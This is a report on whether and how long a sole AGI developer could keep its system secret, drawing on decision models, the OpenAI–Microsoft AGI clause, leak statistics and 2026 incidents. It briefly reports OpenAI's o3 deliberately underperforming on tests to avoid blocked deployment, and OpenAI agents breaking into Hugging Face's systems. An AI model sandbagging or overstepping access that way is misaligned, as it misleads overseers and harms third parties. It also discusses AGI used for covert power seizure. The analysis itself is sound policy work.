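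In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models ignore future generations and most of what people want beyond their own well-being, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this narrow standpoint all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out. He also advises readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers. The finding that safety work is most productive just after AGI arrives depends much less on his ethical assumptions than the exact waiting times do, and it is the part that matters most for a developer without rivals.

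### Fear of misuse and fear of the public

Criminals and terrorists could misuse AGI whether or not its developer has competitors, but only if they can get access to it. Silence helps mainly by not attracting thieves, who are especially dangerous to a sole developer because a stolen copy would create a rival. The developer might therefore keep quiet for weeks or months while it improves its security. It might also privately warn software companies about flaws its system has found, and wait for them to fix those flaws before revealing the system. Permanent silence would leave hospitals, banks and governments unprepared when somebody else builds or steals a similar system.

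A developer's fear of the public could last much longer. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project mentions opponents who might get a project shut down. These opponents need not be building AI. They could include workers who expect to lose their jobs, politicians who want to regulate the company and religious groups that object to AGI itself.

Having no rival could make this fear worse. A company in a race can tell politicians that stopping it would let a more reckless company or a hostile country get there first, but a sole developer can't. It is also the only target for protesters, and an obvious one for officials who enforce competition law. A government that depended on the company to stay ahead of another country would hesitate to close it, but without that competition, closing it might seem safe.

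The leaders of a joint project run by governments have less reason to fear regulation, since those governments are the regulators. They may still fear voters, and officials in one member state may fear that the public in another will demand that their country leave the project.

Waiting might soften the public's reaction to AGI if the developer used the time to prepare, for example by planning payments for displaced workers. Otherwise it postpones the anger and adds the complaint that the company knew and said nothing. Fear of the public is therefore often a poor reason for secrecy. But a developer that cares mostly about avoiding the reaction could keep waiting indefinitely, because the public will probably be just as frightened next month.

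### Gauss's unpublished geometry

The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss kept a major discovery secret for decades, largely because he feared how people would react. Euclid's geometry assumes that through any point not on a straight line, there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians had tried for some 2,000 years to prove this from Euclid's other assumptions. Gauss came to believe that nobody could prove it, and that a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees was equally consistent.

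According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Carl Friedrich Gauss* (2008), Gauss had found some results of this kind before he entered university in 1795, but he accepted the new geometry only slowly and reluctantly. He hinted at his views in public only once, in an 1816 book review, and later complained that critics had thrown mud at them. He encouraged others in private but advised them to keep quiet. In 1824 he told Franz Taurinus, who was trying to prove Euclid's assumption, that the alternative geometry was entirely consistent. *Aus Nichts eine neue Welt* recounts that he insisted the remark stay private.

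Gauss never published his theory of non-Euclidean geometry. János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia discovered it independently, and Gauss learned of Bolyai's work in 1831. He praised both men privately but refused them the public support that would have made the subject respectable. Most mathematicians learned of his views only in the 1860s, after his death.

Gauss's silence harmed other people. The *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* concludes that mathematicians took it to mean that he agreed with the ridicule and neglect of Bolyai and Lobachevsky. When Gauss wrote to Bolyai's father that he had made the discovery first, Bolyai suspected a plot to steal his ideas. Bolyai went on to write more than 10,000 pages of mathematics and published none of them, which *Words That Bent Space* blames on Gauss's letter. Similarly, if the world's leading laboratory had AGI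 and said nothing, politicians might conclude that AGI was still far off.

The case shows that fear of a reaction can keep someone silent for decades without a race, and even after others have published the same discovery. It is less useful for predicting what a company would do. Gauss needed only paper to keep working, had a secure job as director of an observatory, and had no investors or customers waiting for the result. He risked little by writing to a few friends, whereas an AGI project has a large staff and enormous bills.

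Gauss's motives are also uncertain. He feared what he called "the clamor of the Boetians", after an ancient Greek people with a reputation for stupidity, but the American Physical Society's *The Fifth Postulate* suggests that he may mostly have wanted to work in peace. An AGI developer would have more to fear from people who believed its announcement than from the kind of disbelieving mockery Gauss feared.

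### Profit, power and the option to wait

A developer could also keep AGI secret because secrecy is profitable. It could buy shares in chip makers before their prices rose, run a drug company whose discoveries seemed to come from human scientists, or sell software without disclosing that the AGI wrote it. These profits might continue until someone asked how such a small staff did so much work.

But a sole developer could probably earn far more by selling access openly, since it could charge high prices to customers who had nowhere else to go. One researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed by Field and colleagues, saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to trade with the rest of the world, because these companies know much less than others about every field except AI. A hospital group or a shipping company, for example, knows which of its problems are worth solving. AGI could eventually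 learn much of this, but only with access to the organization's records and staff. Profiting in secret is therefore most attractive when the profit depends on other people's ignorance, as in financial trading, or when the developer expects the government to tax or seize any AGI it knows about.

The desire for power could give a developer a longer-lasting reason to wait than the desire for profit. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo warns that a few executives and officials could instruct AGI to help them take over the US government. In a less dramatic case he describes, leaders who had taken reckless risks while building AGI, perhaps with good intentions at the start, might fear that sharing power would put them on trial and ask the system how to avoid it. Without a rival, nobody else would have a comparable AI to detect or resist what they were doing.

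A group could use an AGI to secretly influence elections, markets or officials until the group was too strong to remove, and would then have little reason to hide the system. Unlike threats, this kind of influence doesn't require other people to know about the AGI. In a joint project, members who distrusted each other would watch for such an attempt, and their suspicion might be the best protection against it.

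Finally, waiting lets a developer decide later whether to make an announcement it can't take back. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and announcing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −6 if it is not. Announcing now has an expected value of 2. If a month of tests would show whether the system is safe, and the delay would subtract 1 whatever the result, the developer could wait, announce only if the system is safe, and expect a value of 4. But if the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only reduce the expected value from 2 to 1.

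An announcement can't be undone, but that can justify a delay only while the developer is learning something that might change its decision. It can study its system in private, but it can't learn much about how the public will react until people hear the news. The option to announce also loses value over time, because a developer that waited two years would have to explain why it had concealed the system for that long.

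| Reason for silence | How long it could last without a rival | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | Weeks, perhaps a few months | Confidence that the result is real |
| Testing and security | Months, or a few years if an announcement would force an early release | Slower safety progress |
| Fear of misuse | Weeks or months | Better security and warnings to those at risk |
| Fear of alarm, regulation or shutdown | Indefinitely | A leak, or a developer too strong to stop |
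| Private profit | Indefinitely | Larger profits from open sales, or discovery |
| A wish for power | Indefinitely | Secure power, or somebody who prevents it |
| The permanence of an announcement | As long as the developer is learning | Nothing more to learn in private |

### The decision rule with invented numbers

Under the rule introduced earlier, a developer stays silent for another month while A + T + B is greater than D + hL. A is its advantage over rivals, T is the extra time for testing and security, and B is the backlash it avoids. D is the money and staff it loses by waiting, and hL is the expected damage from a leak.

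| Situation | A | T | B | Value of silence | D | hL | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rivals | 4 | 3 | 2 | **9** | 5 | 2 | **7** |
| Without rivals | 0 | 3 | 2 | **5** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Without rivals, with little to test and no backlash | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 2 | **3** |

With rivals, the benefits of silence total 9 and the drawbacks total 7, so the developer waits. Without rivals, *A*, a reason to hide, falls from 4 to 0. *D*, a reason to hurry, falls from 5 to 1 because delay now postpones most sales instead of losing them. The benefits now total 5 and the drawbacks 3, so the developer still waits.

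Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees described the pressure that *D* represents when they said that no developer can hold back its systems while competitors release theirs. Without competitors, that pressure disappears and *D* falls, though perhaps less than expected. If customers pay by the month, a month's delay loses a month's fees even when they have nowhere else to go, and a company with large debts may need those fees. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer stays silent only if *D* is below 3.

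In the last row, the developer has finished most of its tests and expects no backlash. The benefit of silence is 1 and the drawback is 3, so it should announce. Either change alone would have removed the advantage of waiting, since the benefit and drawback are equal when *T* is 1 and *B* is still 2, or when *T* is 3 and *B* is 0.

A developer may stop waiting as safety work becomes less productive. With the same numbers, suppose that *T* starts at 3 without rivals and halves each month. Silence is worth 5 in the first month, 3.5 in the second and 2.75 in the third, against a constant cost of 3, so the developer announces after two months. If *B* were 4 instead of 2, silence would be worth more than 3 even after *T* had fallen to zero, and the developer would never announce unless the risk or cost of a leak rose. Under this rule, a developer can keep AGI secret indefinitely if it fears the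 public enough, but not if it only wants to test its system.

### The case for openness

Critics can accept every motive above and still think that a developer without rivals should announce quickly, because openness has fewer drawbacks without a race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom worries that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. That danger disappears if nobody can catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but those secrets also matter less when no competitor could use them in time.

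Outside help could be very valuable. If only a few dozen people know about the system, they have to find every flaw in it and judge which warnings to take seriously. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety work. He proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and publishing the company's reasons for believing those models are safe. He would not release the weights.

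A thousand times as many people would not make the work a thousand times faster, since many would repeat each other's tests. But even a moderate improvement would shorten the best wait in Bostrom's timing model. If outside help increased the yearly fall in risk from 50% to 90%, the best wait for a system with a starting risk of 20% would drop from 2.6 years to 1.3, and the risk at launch from 3.4% to 1%. A developer that worried about the people dying during its pause would therefore have a strong reason to announce the system.

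This also changes the decision rule. If secrecy gives the developer testing time worth 3 but deprives it of outside help worth 4, then *T* is −1. Without rivals, and with *B* still at 2, the benefits of silence total 1 and its drawbacks total 3, so the developer should announce even though it fears a backlash.

The developer could reply that an announcement would bring little help unless outside researchers could also use the system. If it gave 10,000 researchers access, thieves could try to bribe or impersonate any of them. An announcement could also start a race by prompting governments that had shown no interest in AGI to fund it. A large lead would make this less serious during a short pause, but a developer that planned to wait five years would have to worry about these new rivals.

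These replies are reasons for the developer to be careful about what it discloses. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, separates technical information, such as source code and data, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. It argues that complete secrecy and complete openness both look really bad. A developer could announce that AGI exists, publish its test results and invite a few hundred trusted researchers into a secure building, while keeping the code and weights private. It would still get much of the outside help, with much less risk of theft.

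The case for openness is strongest against a developer that stays silent to get more time for safety work. It is weaker against one that expects the public to shut it down, because a project that has been shut down can't benefit from better safety research. It has almost no force against a group that wants secret profit or power, since the people who would gain most from an announcement are the ones the group is trying to keep out.

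## How AGI could arrive without anyone declaring it

A developer can keep AGI secret only if it knows it has AGI. If the developer hasn't discovered what its system can do, or if nobody can say which day the system became AGI, the public may find out late even though nobody hid anything. Contracts and publicity also give companies reasons to use the word "AGI" early or late, whatever their systems can do.

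### Why no single day may stand out

OpenAI's founders expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived. "It hasn't played out like that at all", Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports Brockman's view that AGI came in bits and pieces.

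Steady progress makes it hard to say when a system became AGI. Suppose the share of desk work that a company's best system can do as well as a skilled person rises from 60% to 95% over two years, or about 1.5 percentage points a month. No month looks very different from the one before. If AGI means doing "nearly all" cognitive work, the system qualifies about seven months earlier with a threshold of 85% than with one of 95%. The company may never discuss which threshold is right.

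Progress is also uneven across skills. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, the blogger thezvi credited Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, but called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, GPT-5.6 moved the economist Basil Halperin's old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

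In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. He attributes the gap partly to the same bias towards easily checked tasks that affects Anthropic's index.

If AGI means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, the date it arrives depends on the system's weakest skills, which may improve last and attract the least attention. The final step could be an update that stops the system losing track of long, boring projects. Its developers might describe the update as a reliability fix, and it might get less press than a proof of a famous conjecture.

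### Abilities that people discover late

A trained model's weights are fixed, but what it can do also depends on how people use it. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the questions in an arithmetic test, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 18% to 79%. The model itself had not changed, but its users had not known to prompt it this way.

Tools and running time can matter as much as wording. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games with unexplained rules, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With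 a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, it scored up to 99.9%.

More reasoning did not always help. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning and 17.5% at the low setting, so testers could not have found its best result just by increasing the reasoning level. Trying all twelve combinations of harness and reasoning level on this one benchmark cost about $360,000.

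An older model may have had much the same ability. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's list. Opus 5 was already on that list when Astra launched. If the claim is right, people had been using a model that could solve these games before anyone gave it the right software. But Strands Agents benefits from a high score, and programmers who know the games can build some of that knowledge into a harness.

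A company could therefore have AGI for months while believing it did not. A dishonest company could use the same uncertainty to hide a system and later claim it had only just discovered what the system could do. Outsiders would need the company's dated test records to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate delay.

A system may also score lower on a test than it could. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes given wrong answers on purpose when a high score might have prevented its deployment. If an AGI did this, its developers would underestimate it and unknowingly mislead the public about its abilities.

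### One system, three dates

Late discovery makes the choice of definition matter even for a model that never changes. Three definitions from the argument over Astra can be applied to one invented system:

- The consultancy Forrester requires its first stage of AGI to work effectively in a specific domain, under close supervision, on linked tasks that take days. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says it set this test in August 2025.
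- ARC Prize requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
- Huang, in a March 2026 podcast, required the ability to create a $1 billion company.

A laboratory finishes training the system in January 2027 and never changes its weights. It publishes everything it learns about the system on the day it learns it.

| Date | What happens | Definition met |
|---|---|---|
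| January 2027 | The system completes several days of supervised legal research | Forrester's |
| September 2027 | Engineers add memory software, and the system learns any new job as quickly as a person | ARC Prize's |
| March 2029 | A company that the system founded and runs reaches a value of $1 billion | Huang's, as far as anyone can show |

The public hears about AGI immediately under Forrester's definition. ARC Prize's definition gives no delay if the memory software counts as part of the system, but an eight-month delay if only the weights count, because they could have supported this ability since January. Huang's definition gives the least certain date. The system may have been able to create such a company by September 2027, in which case both the public and the laboratory waited 18 months for the evidence.

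In 2030, a critic could be right that the laboratory had AGI for more than two years before the public knew, even if the laboratory had reported every result within a day.

### What a declaration was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI could have changed Microsoft's valuable rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison recounts that Microsoft's commercial rights would become void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

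OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. Declaring it early would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft benefited from every year without a declaration. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it had a strong reason not to declare AGI on doubtful grounds. Outsiders could also try to use the clause, as Elon Musk did in a 2024 lawsuit arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

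A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this judgement with a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits, about $100 billion in total, owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Willison takes this from TechCrunch's summary of a report by The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had given to investors.

The test favoured Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the investors in full. OpenAI would still gain from declaring AGI early, but could no longer justify doing so by the system's intelligence alone. A system could do the work of every accountant and still fail the test if competition kept its price low. The test also left room for dispute because it required the *ability* to generate the money, and the two companies could disagree for years about what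 a product might earn.

The October 2025 agreement replaced this test with the panel of independent experts. The panel's verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, according to Tech Trenches, the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI again stood to gain from an early date. In a hypothetical case, a company that pays its partner a tenth of its $60 billion annual revenue would save $6 billion if the panel confirmed AGI a year sooner. Microsoft stood to gain from delay, though a delay past 2030 would not extend its rights to research methods.

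The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

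| Agreement | Who or what decided | Gained from an early declaration | Gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, if it could show the profits | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Neither, under the contract | Neither, under the contract |

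Both companies gained from giving up the clause. Microsoft no longer risked losing its licence if AGI was declared, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* repeats a report that OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud had prompted the negotiations. The exchange is weak evidence that OpenAI did not expect the panel to verify AGI soon, because it would have been reluctant to promise payments until 2030 if it had been confident of that. But the payments are capped, and access to Amazon's customers may have been worth more to OpenAI.

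The clause had also discouraged secrecy, because OpenAI could stop its payments only by declaring AGI and letting experts examine the claim. Since April 2026, OpenAI has not had that incentive to declare AGI, and Microsoft has had no contractual reason to dispute a declaration.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, 129 days after the clause ended, Brockman closed a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He presented this as his own opinion. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there."

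When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A company can win attention with it, but Brockman may also have meant what he said. The end of the contract clause made it less risky for him to say so, since a similar remark a year earlier could have started a dispute with Microsoft.

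OpenAI had published plenty of evidence that Astra was a strong model, but little that tested it against the charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Even a high GDPval score would not have shown whether Astra met that definition, because the test uses single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work.

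ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, although OpenAI's launch post quoted the foundation's praise for the model. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there may never be a single test, because AGI is supposed to be general.

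Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, objected when Huang posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang, whose company sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, had a financial incentive. He was more positive about the model, writing that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance", according to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

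Marcus's objection to Huang's evidence is sound, and it would apply to Brockman's remark too. But his own standard is harder to defend. He and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tests of whether an AI matches a well-educated adult, and one of them is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few such adults can do. Forrester accuses the critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, but the first stage of its own definition allows close supervision within one domain, which leaves out much of what most people mean by "general".

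### What the episode means for secrecy

Brockman's claim is evidence against the view that companies will always hide AGI. He is OpenAI's president, and he used the word on launch day, before most experts would have, even though the company earned nothing under its contract from it. But OpenAI was about to sell Astra and had little to lose by praising it, so his remark is a poor guide to how the company would treat a system it planned to keep for its own research.

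Whether Brockman announced AGI depends on what Astra can do. If Astra is AGI, the public heard about it by 3 September, though many listeners did not believe it. Otherwise, OpenAI had no AGI to announce.

Investors did not act as though they had learned that AGI existed. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, although the data-centre company CoreWeave's rose by 15%. Halperin thinks interest rates are a better guide than share prices, because people who expect much faster growth should demand higher returns. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, so growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%.

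Roytburg reports that rates were nowhere near that level, and cites a paper that found long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Interest rates reflect what investors expect of the economy, which is not quite the same as whether they think AGI exists. An investor could believe that Astra is AGI and still expect businesses to take decades to make good use of it.

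Repeated claims of AGI make each new one less informative. By Fortune's count, Huang had already declared AGI twice before September. Suppose executives make five such claims over several years and only the last is true. If all five sound the same, a listener who hears one of them would be right to doubt it, because it has a 20% chance of being true. The developer of the first AGI could therefore announce it on the first day and still need months to persuade people.

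An early claim could also make a later secret easier to keep. Once a company has called a released model AGI, the public may stop expecting an announcement. If the company then builds a much stronger system and uses it only internally, it can truthfully say that it announced AGI long ago. Journalists would learn little by asking whether the company has AGI. They would need to ask what its best internal system can do and how long that system can work without help.

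Companies may also stop using the term AGI. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". On 1 December 2026, he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). That is a larger claim than reaching AGI, but the article does not mention AGI.

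## How long such a secret could be kept

A developer may have good reasons to hide AGI and still be unable to. An employee may talk, someone may publish the wrong file, or the system may do something that outsiders notice. How long the secret lasts depends largely on how many people know it and whether anyone believes what leaks.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose *N* people know about an AGI, and each has the same probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. The secret survives for *t* years only if all *N* people keep quiet the whole time, so:

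**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)**

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak within six months is about 22% with 50 insiders and over 99.9% with 2,000. The chance would reach 50% after nearly 17 months for the smaller group and in less than two weeks for the larger one.

The 1% is an assumption, and the best-known attempt to measure *p* gives much lower figures. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three secrets that insiders had exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), flawed forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each, he estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted, then solved for *p* by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out. His results ranged from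 about 0.0004% to 0.02% a year, so 1% is between 40 and 2,400 times higher.

The simple formula gives very different answers with these values:

| Chance that one insider leaks in a year | Leak within six months, 50 insiders | Leak within six months, 2,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0245% (FBI case) | 0.6% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (NSA case) | 0.01% | 0.4% |

If the last row described an AI company, thousands of employees could easily keep AGI secret for half a year. But the NSA figure assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about the programme. Grimes chose high headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. With 300 insiders, *p* would be about 0.04%, a hundred times higher than with 30,000.

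Another problem with the data pushes *p* in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that we therefore cannot know what share of conspiracies fail. Grimes accepts that this may make his estimates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. It is hard to tell whether he is right from three cases and guessed headcounts.

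Grimes's formula also has a flaw that matters for short secrets. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks per year, so that number can never exceed one. Over six months, the formula cannot give a chance of a leak above 39%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. For a hidden cure for cancer known to 714,000 people, Grimes calculates that the chance of a leak would pass 95% after 3.2 years. The simple formula gives about one year with the same *p*. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different error, in how the model handled a changing number of conspirators. The limit remains in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected model.

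For AI companies, the November Axios report is more relevant than any of Grimes's cases. More than two dozen sources discussed unreleased models with Mills. If 5,000 people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about those models, and all the sources were among them, about half a percent of them spoke to one reporter for one article. That makes 1% a year look reasonable, or even low, for secrets of this kind. Employees might guard news of AGI more carefully, though some would also feel a stronger duty to reveal it.

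### Why leaks are not independent

The same article shows the problem with assuming that insiders leak independently. If 2,000 people each had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, fewer than two would leak in an average month, and two dozen leaks at about the same time would be practically impossible. The sources probably spoke because many of them shared a fear about the models.

Insiders also influence each other. A person who sees a colleague speak without being punished may decide to speak too, while a prosecution may silence a whole department. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the work of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. An employee waiting to sell valuable shares has a lot to lose by talking, but much less after selling them. So *p* varies between people and over time, and events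 such as a stock market listing or a round of dismissals can change it for many people at once.

For the same average *p*, this makes a secret more likely to survive. Suppose a company with 2,000 insiders is equally likely to be loyal, with *p* at 0.1%, or unhappy, with *p* at 1.9%, so the average is still 1%. Over six months, a leak has a 63% chance of happening at the loyal company and is almost certain at the unhappy one. The overall chance is about 82%, compared with over 99.9% if each insider independently had a 1% chance of leaking. A company that knows its staff are loyal can therefore be more confident of keeping the secret than the simple model implies, although a single scandal could destroy that loyalty.

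### Buildings, products and prices

Outsiders might discover AGI without an insider's help, starting with the data centres, which are very hard to hide. One H100, an Nvidia AI chip, uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that building one of the largest sites takes about two years and a few thousand construction workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment is easy to see from above, and that researchers can work out a site's capacity by comparing satellite images with building permits.

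Satellite images can't show what software a data center's chips are running. A company would probably run its first AGI in data centers that outsiders already knew about, so the images would show nothing new on the day it succeeded. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it, because companies rent computing power from each other and sometimes keep the arrangement secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power measurements might distinguish AI development from serving customers. That could warn outsiders that a company had moved most of its chips to research, but it would not show whether the research had worked.

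Stix and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could be virtually impossible to detect from outside if it came almost entirely from better software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public lack basic information about how companies use AI internally.

A government with a secret project would need to hide the chips as well as the results. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. The paper reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located only 15% of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find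 more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

Electricity use might not reveal a government project either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could therefore power a large site without connecting it to the public grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

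How a developer uses AGI may reveal more than where it runs. Mathematicians noticed when companies published results from unreleased models in 2026, but a developer that wanted secrecy would not publish such results. It could use the AGI only to improve its next models, and outsiders would see the effects only when it released one. Selling the AGI's work would be harder to hide, because customers and competitors would ask how so few people had done it and would eventually stop accepting "we use AI" as an explanation.

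Purchases of chip makers' shares by the developer or its staff would be a weaker sign. In the United States, investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must report their holdings every quarter, so a large bet would usually become public within a few months. But outsiders would learn only that somebody expected chip makers to do well, as many people without AGI do. Suspicious trades would be more useful to investigators who already had another reason to look.

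### The Mythos drafts

A secret can leak by accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the material separately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, says the likely cause was a default setting in the software Anthropic used for its blog, which made each uploaded file public unless someone chose to keep it private.

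Many of the files were discarded images and logos, and others described a private retreat for European chief executives and one employee's parental leave. But one was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. The draft said that Anthropic had finished training the model and considered it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed", with dramatically higher scores than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also warned that the model was far ahead of any other AI at cyber operations, and set out a plan to give defenders early access.

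Fortune told Anthropic about the files that Thursday, and the company closed off the store. It blamed "human error" and called the documents early drafts. It confirmed that it was training and testing a new model, which it described as "a step change" and its most capable so far. Some customers already had early access. The public heard about Mythos from the company in late March, before the formal announcement in April.

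The draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak probably brought the news forward by only a few weeks. The leak is better evidence of how easily a company can reveal a model by accident than of how long it could hide one. A company keeping AGI secret would have no reason to write a launch post, but it would still write test reports, plans and messages to its board, any of which could leak.

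Five days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Two such mistakes in a week may be a coincidence, or the company may have been moving too fast to check its settings. If it was moving too fast, accidents tend to come in groups, as deliberate leaks do.

### The Hugging Face attack as a disclosure

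The other major case from 2026 revealed a model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" that it had been testing internally.

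On 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the second model was a research prototype for internal use only, although "pre-release" had made it sound like a coming product. OpenAI also said that staff had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called it Internal Model 1 and described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of several research models that had begun a late stage of training in May and June, so the public learned of it less than three months after that stage began. No product launch would have revealed the model, and without the attack outsiders might never have heard of it.

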